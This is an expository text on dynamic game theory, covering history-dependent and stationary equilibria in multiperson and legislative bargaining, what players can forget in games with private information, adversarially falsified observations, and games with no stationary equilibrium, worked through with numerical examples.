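When Cleo joins Ada and Ben, the three take turns proposing a division. The other two respond in sequence, and the division takes effect only if both accept it. In the stationary equilibrium, the proposer, the next proposer and the third player get shares in the ratio 1 : δ : δ², or about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 for δ = 0.9.

If the players use history, any division is possible once δ is at least 1/2. Okbay (2012), in *One-memory in multiperson bargaining*, credits the discovery that patient players can support every division to Shaked in 1986. A simple construction of this kind works as follows:

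- At every date there is a planned division, which at the start is the target. The proposer proposes it and the others accept.
- If the proposer proposes anything else, the responder with the smaller share refuses (Ben, say, if the shares are equal and he is a responder). The new plan gives the whole pie to the player who refused.
- If someone refuses the planned division, the plan stays the same.

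Suppose the target gives everything to Cleo. If Ada, who moves first, instead proposed a third for each, Ben would refuse, because under these rules he would get the whole pie next period, which is worth 0.9 to him today. Ada would end up with nothing either way, so she may as well propose the target.

The threat works against any other proposal too. Two responders can't both get more than half the pie, so at least one is offered 1/2 or less, and the whole pie next period is worth at least that much when δ is 1/2 or more. The punishment is also credible. Suppose Cleo is to receive everything and Ben is the next proposer. Ben gets nothing by handing over the pie, but he would also get nothing from any other proposal, because one of the others would refuse it in the hope of getting everything. The player who has to accept zero can't gain by refusing, since the plan would not change.

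For δ below 1/2, some divisions are impossible. Nobody can get more than δ by refusing, so Ada can offer each responder slightly more than δ and keep almost 1 − 2δ, which means no equilibrium can leave her with nothing. With n players, the threshold becomes 1/(n − 1) because the proposer has to satisfy n − 1 responders, so larger groups need less patience to support every division. For two players the threshold is 1, which no discount factor reaches. Ada can always offer a single responder enough to accept and still keep a share, but she can't do this with two patient responders if either could get the whole pie by refusing.

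Players don't even need to be patient if the responders vote simultaneously, a version that Ulm University sets as an exercise. If both responders always veto a departure from the plan, neither can get it accepted alone, whatever it offers. Each veto is a best reply at every discount factor, but only because the other responder's veto would block the proposal anyway.

### Majority voting

Legislatures usually decide by majority. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989), an odd number n of legislators divide a dollar. In each session, every legislator is equally likely to be drawn as the proposer. The legislators vote one after another, and the proposal passes if a majority supports it, counting the proposer. If it fails, a new session begins one period later with a new draw.

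In a stationary equilibrium, each legislator has a price m and votes for any proposal that offers at least that much. The proposer buys the (n − 1)/2 votes needed, choosing partners at random, and offers everyone else nothing. A legislator who votes against a proposal and brings it down will be the next proposer with probability 1/n. Otherwise, she has an even chance of being one of the partners. Her price has to equal what she expects from waiting:

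m = δ · { (1/n) · [1 − (n − 1)m/2] + ((n − 1)/n) · (m/2) }

The terms in m on the right cancel, which leaves m = δ/n. With five legislators and δ = 0.9, a legislator votes for a proposal that gives them at least 0.18. The proposer gives two partners 0.18 each, keeps 0.64 and gives the other two nothing. Before the draw, each legislator expects 0.2·0.64 + 0.4·0.18 = 0.2, an equal share.

Acemoglu shows that the stationary equilibrium is unique by arguing that all legislators must demand the same share for their votes. If proposers chose one legislator as a partner more often than another, she would expect more from the next session and demand a larger share for her vote, and proposers would then prefer the one who demanded less.

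Bargaining with a known end can produce the same proposals. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) explain that if the legislators have only two sessions, the proposer in the second keeps the whole dollar. Everyone therefore expects 1/n from the second session, so a vote in the first again costs δ/n.

### Supporting any division by majority

As with unanimity, strategies that depend on history can support any division of the dollar. Acemoglu proves this for five or more legislators whose discount factor satisfies

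δ ≥ (n + 1) / (2(n − 1))

For five legislators, the condition is δ ≥ 0.75. The class notes give Baron and Ferejohn's own condition as δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is δ > 0.875 for five legislators. δ = 0.9 satisfies both conditions.

Everyone is supposed to propose the planned division and vote for it. If Ada proposes something else, three of the other four legislators vote it down, and the next proposer has to offer a new division that gives Ada nothing and rewards those three. For example, if she proposes a fifth for each legislator, the three reject it because they expect a third each in the next session, which is worth 0.3 today, more than the 0.2 she offers.

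Ada cannot avoid this by making a more generous proposal. Even if she keeps nothing, the three of the four other legislators with the smallest offers get at most three quarters of the dollar between them. The whole dollar next period is worth 0.9 today, which is enough to make all three better off. In general, rejecting a proposal takes (n + 1)/2 of the n − 1 other legislators, which gives the condition on δ.

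Ada may also be the next proposer, but she gains nothing by departing from the new plan, because another majority would form against her. A member of the majority that is supposed to reject Ada's proposal would lose her reward if she helped it pass. Nobody gains by rejecting the planned division, since doing so only delays it.

The scheme fails with three legislators. Both of the others would have to vote against Ada, but she can offer each of them half the dollar, and they cannot both get more than that by waiting. This case matters because experimenters have studied it. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018), in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining*, note that subjects often make offers other than the stationary one, in which a single partner gets δ/3, and that agreement sometimes takes more than one session. These results are evidence against the stationary equilibrium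 as a description of behaviour, but they do not show that subjects punish past proposals, since mistakes or a concern for fairness could also produce them.

The table compares the two theorems. The middle column uses δ = 0.9.

| Legislators | Proposer's share in the stationary equilibrium | Lowest δ at which Acemoglu's theorem supports any division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | not covered |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
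| 7 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 101 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The rule for choosing proposers greatly affects the Markov prediction but hardly affects the prediction when strategies are unrestricted. The punishments still work if the legislators propose in a fixed order. But Ali, Bernheim and Fan showed in 2014, as Acemoglu reports, that the current proposer then takes the whole dollar in every Markov perfect equilibrium. This holds whenever a majority of legislators always know they will not be the next proposer.

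Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo take turns, in that order, proposing how to divide a dollar, and decide by majority. Their discount factor is δ < 1. Ada needs one vote, and Cleo will not propose next. If Ada has to pay at least ε > 0 for a vote, there must be some chance that Ben will pay Cleo at least ε/δ in the next period. Ben would pay Cleo that much only if Ada's vote cost at least as much, so there must be some chance that Cleo will pay Ada at least ε/δ² in the period after. Repeating the argument, the payments would eventually exceed a dollar, which is impossible, so votes cost nothing. Under Markov strategies, this seemingly fair rotation removes the uncertainty about who proposes next that would otherwise give the other legislators bargaining power.

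### How much memory the punishments need

The class notes object that strategies supporting any division require legislators to know the complete history. This would be unrealistic if δ represents the chance of re-election, because new members may not know what happened before they arrived. If the punishments required legislators to remember a long history, that would be a good reason to disregard them.

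The simple three-player scheme requires players to remember slightly more than the previous period. Suppose Ada has departed from the plan and Ben should now give the whole pie to Cleo. Instead he proposes the original target, and someone refuses it. A player who remembers only this refused proposal can't tell whether Ben followed the plan or broke it, so doesn't know whether to punish him.

In *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017) found strategies that avoid such problems. Players condition their actions only on what happened in the current and previous periods. If they are patient enough, any proposal can still be the equilibrium outcome, accepted unanimously in the first period. The strategies involve no randomization, and the players may have different discount factors. Perpetual disagreement is also possible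 in equilibrium, although it leaves everyone with nothing.

Okbay seems to reach the opposite conclusion for the multiplayer version of Rubinstein's game. If players may use only "one-memory" strategies, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is unique and generalises Rubinstein's. Both results are theorems, so they must assume different bargaining rules or different limits on what players may remember. Whether a legislator who remembers only the previous session knows enough to support any division therefore depends on details that the phrase "one period of memory" does not specify. Short memory alone is a weak argument for stationary strategies.

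### Should bargainers ignore the past?

Baron and Ferejohn responded to the multiplicity of equilibria by requiring players to expect the same continuation payoffs whenever the agenda, the possible next proposers and the available strategies are the same. This is close to Maskin and Tirole's principle that players should treat equivalent subgames alike. Researchers still make this assumption. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) use a class of stationary equilibria to study legislatures in which members can amend a proposal before the final vote. They find longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted for this case, so restricting players to stationary strategies does not guarantee immediate agreement when the rules allow amendments.

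Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, tried to derive stationary behaviour from a preference for simplicity. They studied bargaining under unanimity and assumed that players prefer simpler strategies, measuring complexity by the length of memory. In an equilibrium with immediate agreement, nobody carries out a punishment. A player could therefore forget the rules for punishing without lowering her share, and even a slight preference for simplicity gives her a reason to do so.

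Chatterjee and Sabourian prove that with such costs, n players in Nash equilibrium agree no later than period n, and that their strategies produce stationary behaviour. But complexity costs alone do not determine the division. Each player might insist on a fixed share at every date, which requires no memory. If the shares add up to 1, nobody can gain by asking for more. The threat to refuse slightly less is not credible, because a player would rather accept such an offer than wait. But Nash equilibrium does not require her to respond sensibly to offers that are never made.

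Adding noise (small random errors) solves this problem. Players then sometimes receive unexpected offers, so their responses affect their expected payoffs. Chatterjee and Sabourian show that with both complexity costs and noise, the only division that remains is the one from the stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* cites their paper for the claim that assuming stationarity loses nothing if players dislike complexity. That claim is too strong for the division of the pie, because the result also depends on noise.

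Rubinstein objected that stationarity assumes more than simple behaviour, because it also restricts what players believe about each other. Suppose Ada's strategy is always to demand half the pie, but she has demanded 60% in each of the first 17 periods. If strategies are stationary, Ben must still expect her to demand half next time. Yet if he believes she is limited to simple, unchanging rules, he should expect her to demand 60% again. Stationarity therefore prevents players from learning from experience, which is much of what a sequential model is supposed to capture. For this reason, Binmore and colleagues do not assume stationarity in the two-player game, where the uniqueness theorem already makes it unnecessary.

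Maskin and Tirole were sympathetic but did not accept this as a criticism of Markov strategies. In their view, Rubinstein's example describes players who are unsure about each other's preferences. If Ada keeps demanding 60%, Ben might conclude that she is more patient than he thought. The appropriate concept is then Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which beliefs about a player's preferences change with her behaviour.

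The two-player game supports their reply, because its only subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires Ben to ignore the 17 demands, even without assuming stationarity. Ben's strange beliefs come from the assumption that he is certain of Ada's preferences and future rationality. But the reply does not cover the three-player game. Under Shaked's result, players with known preferences can use a past proposal to decide whom to reward next. They learn nothing about one another's patience or tastes, and need only share an expectation about how the others will respond. A model of learning about preferences would not eliminate these equilibria or give the players a reason to abandon them.

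## Private information: what players can forget without losing equilibrium payoffs

In most of the games so far, every player saw the state and everyone's past actions. When players have private information, there may be no state that they can all condition on. Suppose Ada and Ben run competing firms, and each knows only their own costs. Ben sees Ada's prices, but what he can infer from them about her costs depends on her strategy. If she charges a low price only when her costs are low, Ben can infer from a low price that her costs are low, but he learns nothing from it if she charges that price whatever her costs are.

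A single decision maker who cannot see the state can replace it with her belief, meaning the probability she gives to each possible state, and forget everything else without loss. She updates this belief from her own actions and observations in the same way whatever strategy she is using. But in a game, Ben cannot calculate his belief about Ada's costs without knowing her strategy, and her best strategy may depend on how he will respond to that belief.

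Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, worked out what players can safely forget in games with finitely many periods, states and actions. Each player i has a history hᵢ, which contains everything she has observed, and a summary kᵢ. She can update the summary using only its previous value and her new information. The rule for making summaries is fixed in advance, independently of anyone's strategy. For strategies based on summaries to form an equilibrium, it must be the case that no player can gain by switching to a strategy that uses her full history.

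Subgame perfection rules out few equilibria here, because a subgame cannot begin while a player is unsure what has happened. Tang and colleagues mainly use two other equilibrium concepts. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her expected payoff at the start of the game by changing her strategy. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must also be optimal after every history, given her beliefs. Those beliefs must be the limit of the ones she would hold if everyone made every possible mistake with a small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero.

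### Two kinds of sufficient summary

A summary is good enough for a player's own decisions if it predicts her payoff and her next summary as well as her full history does. For every action uᵢ, with rᵢ as her payoff this period, this means

P(next kᵢ | hᵢ, uᵢ) = P(next kᵢ | kᵢ, uᵢ)

E(rᵢ | hᵢ, uᵢ) = E(rᵢ | kᵢ, uᵢ)

The players' summaries are mutually sufficient if these equations hold for each player whenever all the others base their strategies only on their own summaries. Ada can then forget everything but her summary, as long as Ben does the same.

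A unilaterally sufficient summary has to work even if the other players remember everything. Write x for the hidden state and h₋ᵢ for the other players' histories. The requirement is that

P(x, hᵢ, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ) = F(hᵢ | kᵢ) · Φ(x, h₋ᵢ | kᵢ)

for all strategies, where F may depend on player i's own strategy but not on the others', and Φ on theirs but not on hers. In other words, once we know Ada's summary, the details she has forgotten tell us nothing more about the state or about what Ben knows. The odds of those details also do not depend on how Ben plays.

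Tang and colleagues prove that mutually sufficient summaries guarantee at least one equilibrium in strategies based on them, which is claim (b) for games with private information. If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, such strategies also preserve every equilibrium payoff, which is claim (c). Both theorems hold for Bayes-Nash and sequential equilibrium. Unilateral sufficiency for every player implies mutual sufficiency, but not the other way round.

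### How the proofs work

The existence proof starts like Fink's. If Ben's strategy depends only on his summary, Ada faces a Markov decision problem in which her own summary is the state. She therefore has a best reply based on her summary, and no strategy that uses her full history can do better. Kakutani's theorem would then give a pair of mutual best replies if those replies varied continuously enough with the opponent's strategy.

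Ada's predictions are conditional probabilities. To find the chance of her next summary given the current one, she divides by the probability of the current one, which may be zero under some of Ben's strategies. Her predictions can then jump after a tiny change in his strategy. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by first requiring every player to choose every action with probability at least ε, so that every summary can occur. They find an equilibrium under that restriction and let ε shrink to zero. The same sequence of strategies supplies the beliefs that a sequential equilibrium needs.

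For payoff preservation, the proof replaces Ada's strategy g with a copy that averages over what she has forgotten:

copy(u | k) = Σ over h of g(u | h) · F(h | k)

This is the Derman and Strauch construction, with the summary in place of the state. In the pasture example, such copies gave the herders a reason to deviate, because the weights in each herder's average depended on how the other herder played.

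Under unilateral sufficiency, the weights F don't depend on Ben's strategy. The copy therefore gives every player the same payoff as the original, whatever strategy Ben uses. Any deviation that would benefit Ben against the copy would also benefit him against the original, so the strategies remain an equilibrium when Ada switches to her copy. Ben can then switch to his copy, followed by each remaining player in turn.

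For sequential equilibrium, the proof has one more step. It shows that, when everyone makes occasional mistakes, Ada's switch also leaves Ben's decision problem unchanged after every history, and then lets the probability of mistakes go to zero.

### An example that separates the two notions

Tang and colleagues give a two-step game in which summaries are mutually but not unilaterally sufficient. Ada first decides whether to take 1 from Ben. Ben sees her choice and then either adds 1 to her payoff or subtracts 1 from it, with no effect on his own.

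Suppose Ben forgets what Ada did. He earns nothing in the second step whatever he does, so forgetting cannot hurt his later decision, and the summaries are mutually sufficient. But Ada now always takes the 1, because he treats her the same in either case. He gets −1 in every equilibrium based on these summaries.

If Ben remembers, he can add 1 to Ada's payoff if she took nothing and subtract 1 if she took something. She then gets 1 by leaving him alone and 0 by taking, so she leaves him alone and he gets 0. In other equilibria, his reactions make her indifferent and she takes with some probability, so his payoff can be anything between −1 and 0.

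Forgetting fails the unilateral test because the odds of what Ben has forgotten are the odds that Ada takes the money. These depend on her strategy, so F would have to depend on it too. Ben can predict his own payoff without the information, but he needs it to influence Ada.

### Public history cannot be dropped

In a repeated game with public actions and no other state, any summary that all players share is mutually sufficient, even an empty one, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody remembers anything. Tang and colleagues point out that such summaries are not always unilaterally sufficient, and that using them may rule out some equilibrium payoffs.

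A unilaterally sufficient summary can never merge two public histories that could both occur. Suppose Ada's summary merged h and h′, and everyone played strategies that gave both histories positive probability. By the equation that defines unilateral sufficiency, the probability that Ada has seen h while Ben has seen h′ would be F(h)·Φ(h′), which is positive. This is impossible because the history is public, so Ada and Ben must have seen the same one. The same argument applies to anything that Ada and at least one other player both know.

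Tang and colleagues also show that in games with visible states, of the kind Maskin and Tirole studied, the current state is mutually sufficient but not, in general, unilaterally sufficient. This matches the pasture example, where a Markov equilibrium existed but lost half the payoff.

A summary can preserve equilibrium payoffs without being unilaterally sufficient. In the prisoner's dilemma with a known last period, players lose no equilibrium payoffs by forgetting the public history, because defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The same is true in finite-horizon zero-sum games with visible states, where every equilibrium gives the value of the game. These results depend on the payoffs, whereas unilateral sufficiency depends only on who knows what and how the game evolves. A unilaterally sufficient summary preserves equilibrium payoffs for any payoff functions that depend on the current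 state and actions.

### Old private information can go

The theorem is useful for outdated private information. In one model that Tang and colleagues examine, each player has a private state, such as a firm's costs. Everyone's actions are public, there may be noisy public signals about the private states, and the chance events that affect different players are independent. A player may then forget her past private states and keep only the current one, along with the entire public history.

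Suppose Ada's cost is low or high with equal probability in each period, independently of everything else. At date 1 she charges a low price if her cost is low and tosses a coin if it is high. At date 2, when her cost is low, she charges a low price only if her cost at date 1 was high. If her price at date 1 was low, the chance that her cost was high then is

(1/2 · 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3

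Under the copy, Ada therefore charges a low price at date 2 with probability 1/3 when her cost is low and her last price was low. Ben can't distinguish this from her original strategy because he never sees her costs. The 1/3 comes from Ada's strategy at date 1, and Ben can't change it. Her old cost served only as a private way to randomize, so a fresh random draw can replace it.

This would not work if the two firms' costs at date 1 were correlated, because Ada's old cost would then be evidence about Ben's old cost, which might still affect his price.

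Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos had already shown in 2019 that strategies that ignore old private states can produce every equilibrium payoff in a closely related model. But they had not shown that those strategies form an equilibrium, which does not follow, as the herders' copied strategies showed.

### Payoffs that depend on strange beliefs

Payoff preservation can fail under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a weaker equilibrium concept. It requires players to act optimally given their beliefs and to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule after events that can occur under the equilibrium strategies, but it allows any beliefs after other events.

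Tang and colleagues show the effect in a two-stage game. Ada and Ben each privately toss a coin with −1 and +1 on its two sides. Ben first decides whether to gain 0.2 by reducing Ada's payoff by 1. They then simultaneously name −1, 0 or +1. Ada earns 1 if she names either 0 or the number Ben tossed. Ben loses 1 if they name the same number. The number Ada tossed doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

To deter Ben, Ada must threaten to name each of the three numbers with substantial probability. Otherwise he can take the 0.2 and then safely name a number she avoids. But 0 always earns her 1, so she is willing to name −1 only if she is certain that his coin shows −1, and +1 only if she is certain it shows +1. She can't be certain of both, so no single belief makes her willing to name all three numbers.

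Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium avoids this by allowing Ada's belief to depend on her own coin. If Ben unexpectedly takes the 0.2, she becomes certain that his coin matches hers. She is then willing to name the number on her coin with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Ben can't see her coin, so he expects each number with probability 1/3. If he took the 0.2, he would lose 1/3 on average at the second stage, so he leaves it, and Ada earns 1.

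If Ada forgets her coin after the first stage, she can hold only one belief, and the threat fails. Ben takes the 0.2, and she earns at most 0 in total. Yet her coin is unilaterally irrelevant at that stage in the sense of the theorem. Sequential equilibrium rules out the threat even if she remembers her coin, because it gives her no evidence about Ben's. The payoff she loses by forgetting therefore depends on a belief she has no reason to hold, so this example is better evidence against the weak equilibrium concept than against forgetting.

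Watson's stricter version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium has the same problem. Battigalli's version avoids this problem in two-player games, where it coincides with sequential equilibrium. Tang and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it also preserves payoffs with three or more players.

### Replacing public history with a belief

Keeping the entire public history can still require a lot of memory. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues developed a way to compress it in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012). They divide each player's information into a common part, which everyone knows, and a private part. An imaginary coordinator for each player sees only the common information and chooses a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of the player's private information. The coordinators all know the same things, so they play a game with symmetric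 information.

Under certain conditions, the state of the coordinators' game is a belief, based only on the common information, about the physical state and everyone's private information. A Markov perfect equilibrium of that game gives a Nash equilibrium of the original one, which Nayyar and colleagues call a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium. They find these equilibria by backward induction, solving a one-period game with private information at each step.

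Tang and colleagues show that the common belief and a player's private information form a mutually sufficient summary if the common belief does not depend on the players' strategies. This condition holds, for example, if all actions are public and every private observation becomes public one period later, since nobody then has to infer past observations from past actions. Mutual sufficiency guarantees that an equilibrium based on the summary exists. But two public histories can lead to the same belief, so the summary is not unilaterally sufficient in general, and using only the summary may lose some equilibrium payoffs.

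*Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) shows that, under further assumptions, games with linear dynamics, quadratic payoffs and normally distributed noise have exactly one equilibrium of this kind. These games may still have other Nash equilibria that do not treat the common belief as the state.

### When the belief depends on the strategies

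In many games, actions reveal private information, so the common belief does depend on the strategies. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis extended the approach to a class of such games in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015). Players calculate the common belief from the strategies in use and base their actions on it and their private information. A step-by-step procedure finds such an equilibrium whenever the procedure has a solution. Ouyang and his co-authors conjectured that one always exists.

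*Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) disproves the conjecture with an example. It studies teams whose members share observations after a delay. In these games, equilibria always exist if players compress only their private information, but may not exist if they also compress the common information into a belief.

Tang and colleagues give a short counterexample, a zero-sum game that we can describe with a coin. The coin starts as heads or tails with equal probability, and only Ada sees it. She either leaves it, which earns her a bonus of 1/6, or turns it over. Ben sees whether she turned it but not which side is up, and then he names a side. If he names the side that is up, he pays her 2 for heads or 1 for tails. Otherwise he pays nothing.

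In the game's only equilibrium, Ada makes the coin end up heads with probability 1/3, whichever side she first sees. Ben names heads with probability 1/2 if she turned the coin and 1/6 if she left it. Ada's expected payoff is then the same whether she turns the coin or leaves it. If it first showed tails, turning it earns her 2·(1/2) = 1 and leaving it earns her 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. If it first showed heads, leaving it earns her 1/6 + 2·(1/6) = 1/2 and turning it also earns her 1/2.

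Ben is indifferent too. After either action, he believes the coin shows heads with probability 1/3, so he loses 2/3 on average whichever side he names. But because his belief is the same after both actions, under a strategy based on beliefs he must name heads with the same probability β after both. If the coin first showed tails, Ada is indifferent only if 2β = 1/6 + (1 − β), which gives β = 7/18. If it first showed heads, she is indifferent only if 1/6 + 2β = 1 − β, which gives β = 5/18. No single β satisfies both conditions, so the game has no equilibrium based on beliefs. The same argument works for any bonus above 0 and below 1/3.

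Ben has to remember what Ada did even though it tells him nothing about the coin. His response to the past keeps the other player indifferent, as the entrants' responses do in the chain store game. Adding small private payoff shocks of Harsanyi's kind would not remove this equilibrium. Ben's probability of naming heads would then depend only on his belief, and in equilibrium his beliefs after Ada's two actions would differ very slightly, just enough to make that probability close to 1/2 after one and 1/6 after the other. Each of these games with shocks would have an equilibrium based on beliefs, but even small errors in Ben's belief would change his behaviour greatly.

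Tang and colleagues leave open whether some other strategy-dependent summary could guarantee an equilibrium or preserve all equilibria. More recent work studies zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs, in which each player sees different noisy measurements of the state. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) reports that equilibrium strategies in these games appear in general to be infinite-dimensional, so no finite list of numbers would be an adequate summary. For the finite-horizon version, *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) develops an algorithm that computes beliefs and strategies jointly, because each depends on the other. Both papers cover only this class of games and do not answer the general question.

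### An adversary who falsifies observations

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, studied a game in which an agent acts on reports about the state, and an adversary who knows the true state chooses each report from a permitted set. For example, an attacker might be able to alter a robot's camera image only slightly. The adversary loses whatever the agent gains. In a discounted zero-sum game where both players see the state, restricting them to Markov strategies would not change the equilibrium payoffs, but here it changes the outcome.

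In their main example, the agent first goes left or right. Going left leads to state 2 or 3, and going right leads to state 1 or 2, with equal odds in each case. The adversary may report state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1. The agent then bets or passes, with these payoffs (a third option is never better than passing):

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | −2 | 2 | −2 |
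| Pass | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An adversary with memory can hold the agent's average payoff to 0 by always reporting 3 after the agent goes left and 2 after the agent goes right. The reports then contain no information, so betting earns 0 on average and passing earns −1/2. The agent can guarantee an average of 0 by always betting.

A Markov adversary must treat state 2 the same way whether the agent went left or right. Let q be the probability that the adversary reports state 2 truthfully. The agent earns (3q − 1)/2 by going left and betting only if the report is 2, and (2 − 3q)/2 by going right and betting only if the report is 3. The average of these payoffs is 1/4 for every q, so an agent who tosses a coin to choose between the two plans gets 1/4 against any Markov adversary. The adversary can hold the agent to this amount by setting q = 1/2 and always reporting state 1 as 2 and state 3 truthfully.

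Kaplowitz and colleagues describe 1/4 as the value when both sides use Markov strategies. But an agent who tosses a coin between the plans has to remember which one it chose, which a Markov agent cannot do. Let m be the smaller of a Markov agent's probabilities of betting after a report of 2 and after a report of 3. In state 2, the adversary can send whichever report makes the agent bet with probability m, which gives the agent 3m − 1. In states 1 and 3, the adversary can report 2 and 3 respectively, so the agent bets with probability at least m and gets at most −2m. State 2 occurs half the time, so the agent averages at most (m − 1)/2, which is never above 0.

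This game has no equilibrium if both sides must use Markov strategies. The better of the two plans is a Markov reply that earns the agent at least 1/4 against any Markov adversary, but the adversary has a Markov reply to any Markov agent that holds the agent's payoff to 0 or less. Claim (b) therefore fails, as it did in the Big Match, even though this game lasts only two periods. The current report is not a sufficient summary for the agent even against a Markov adversary, because what the agent can infer from the report depends on whether the agent went left or right.

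When states are hidden, the starting state also matters. In Shapley's games, a single stationary strategy is optimal from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, with falsified observations, the agent may have no strategy that is optimal from every starting state, even if it can use its whole history. In their example, always choosing one action earns the agent the maximum from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, the agent must at some point try the other action after seeing only reports of state 1. But if the game starts in state 3, the adversary can send the same reports, and trying the other action then lowers the agent's payoff. The best strategy therefore depends on how likely each starting state is.

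Kaplowitz and colleagues also developed an algorithm that computes approximate equilibria with full histories for a given starting distribution. Its computing time on randomly generated games rose roughly 20 to 30 times for every two periods added. They applied it to a short version of the Atari game Freeway, in which the agent begins in one of two nearly identical situations. Memory helped the agent detect false reports in this game. The agent scored about 0.817 when both sides could use history and about 0.759 when both used Markov strategies, compared with 0.857 when there was no adversary.

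## Games with no stationary equilibrium

The game with falsified reports has no Markov equilibrium because one player cannot see the state. Even when everyone sees everything, a stationary equilibrium may not exist if players do not discount or if there are infinitely many states. Every finite discounted game has one. In the Big Match, which is undiscounted, Ada needed a record of Ben's past picks, but players in the next game need only the date.

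### Three players who take turns

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*, studied a game with three players, here Ada, Ben and Cleo. In every period each of them either continues or quits. They earn nothing while all three continue, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. Nobody discounts, and if nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0. The final payoffs are:

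| Who quits | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ada and Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo and Ada | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players sit in a circle, with Ben after Ada, Cleo after Ben, and Ada after Cleo. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. So Ada hopes that Cleo will quit and fears that Ben will. When Ada quits, she gets 0 if Cleo quits in the same period and 1 otherwise.

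In a stationary profile, Ada, Ben and Cleo quit with fixed probabilities a, b and c in every period. If all three probabilities are zero, any player can gain 1 by quitting. If only Ada ever quits, Cleo ends up with 0 and would do better by quitting. If Ada and Ben both sometimes quit but Cleo never does, Ada gets nothing by waiting for Ben, so she quits immediately. But then Ben prefers to continue and collect 3. By symmetry, the same arguments cover every other case in which one or two players quit.

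That leaves the case in which all three sometimes quit. None of them can quit for certain, because the next player in the circle would then never quit. Each must therefore be indifferent between quitting now and waiting for one of the others to do so. For Ada this means

1 − c = c(3 − 2b) / (b + c − bc)

which simplifies to

b = c(2 + c) / (1 + c²)

For any c between 0 and 1, this makes b larger than c, so Ben must quit more often than Cleo. The same calculation for the other two players shows that Cleo must quit more often than Ada, and Ada more often than Ben. These requirements contradict each other, so the game has no stationary equilibrium.

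The game also has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, meaning a stationary profile from which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. If at least one of the quitting probabilities stays away from zero, a near-equilibrium would have to lie close to one of the profiles just excluded. The case where all three are tiny needs a separate argument because payoffs jump to 0 when nobody ever quits. With tiny probabilities, two players almost never quit together, so only each player's share of the quitting matters. No share can be negligible. If Ada's were, Ben would get close to 1 only by doing nearly all the quitting himself, and Ada would then get about 0 when she could get 1 by quitting. Ada is willing to quit only if Ben's share is at least about twice Cleo's, since otherwise waiting is worth more than 1 to her. By the same reasoning, Cleo's share must be at least about twice Ada's, and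 Ada's at least about twice Ben's. Together, these conditions require Ben's share to be at least about eight times itself, which is impossible because his share isn't negligible.

Discounting restores a stationary equilibrium because players lose by waiting. With δ = 0.99, it is an equilibrium for each player to quit with probability about 0.0096 in every period. This probability shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, just as Ada's chance of predicting 1 did in the Big Match. If the players kept these probabilities but stopped discounting, each would get about 1.33, but any one player could get about 1.5 by never quitting.

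Now suppose the players can use the date. Ada tosses a coin at date 1 to decide whether to quit, Ben does the same at date 2 and Cleo at date 3, and they repeat this cycle until somebody quits. The two players whose turn it is not always continue. Their expected payoffs g satisfy

g = ½·(1, 3, 0) + ¼·(0, 1, 3) + ⅛·(3, 0, 1) + ⅛·g

so g = (1, 2, 1). If Ada continues at date 1, the players face the same situation with Ben first in line, and their payoffs from then on are (1, 1, 2). Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, uses these numbers to check what each player can get at date 1:

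| | By quitting | By continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | ½·0 + ½·1 = ½ | ½·3 + ½·1 = 2 |
| Cleo | ½·1 + ½·1 = 1 | ½·0 + ½·2 = 1 |

No player gains by deviating at date 1 or, by symmetry, at any later date. A player also cannot gain by deviating forever, because the other two keep tossing coins and will eventually end the game.

The players can avoid the contradiction in the stationary case by taking turns. At Ada's turn, Ben moves next, then Cleo, so if Ada never quits, Ben is twice as likely as Cleo to end the game. Waiting is then worth 3·⅓ = 1 to her, the same as quitting. Similarly, at Ben's turn Cleo is twice as likely as Ada to end the game, and at Cleo's turn Ada is twice as likely as Ben. Each ratio needs to hold only at one player's turn, while fixed probabilities would have to satisfy all three at once.

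As long as the game is still going, every player has always continued, so the history contains no information except the date. Every strategy in this game is therefore Markov, but no equilibrium is stationary.

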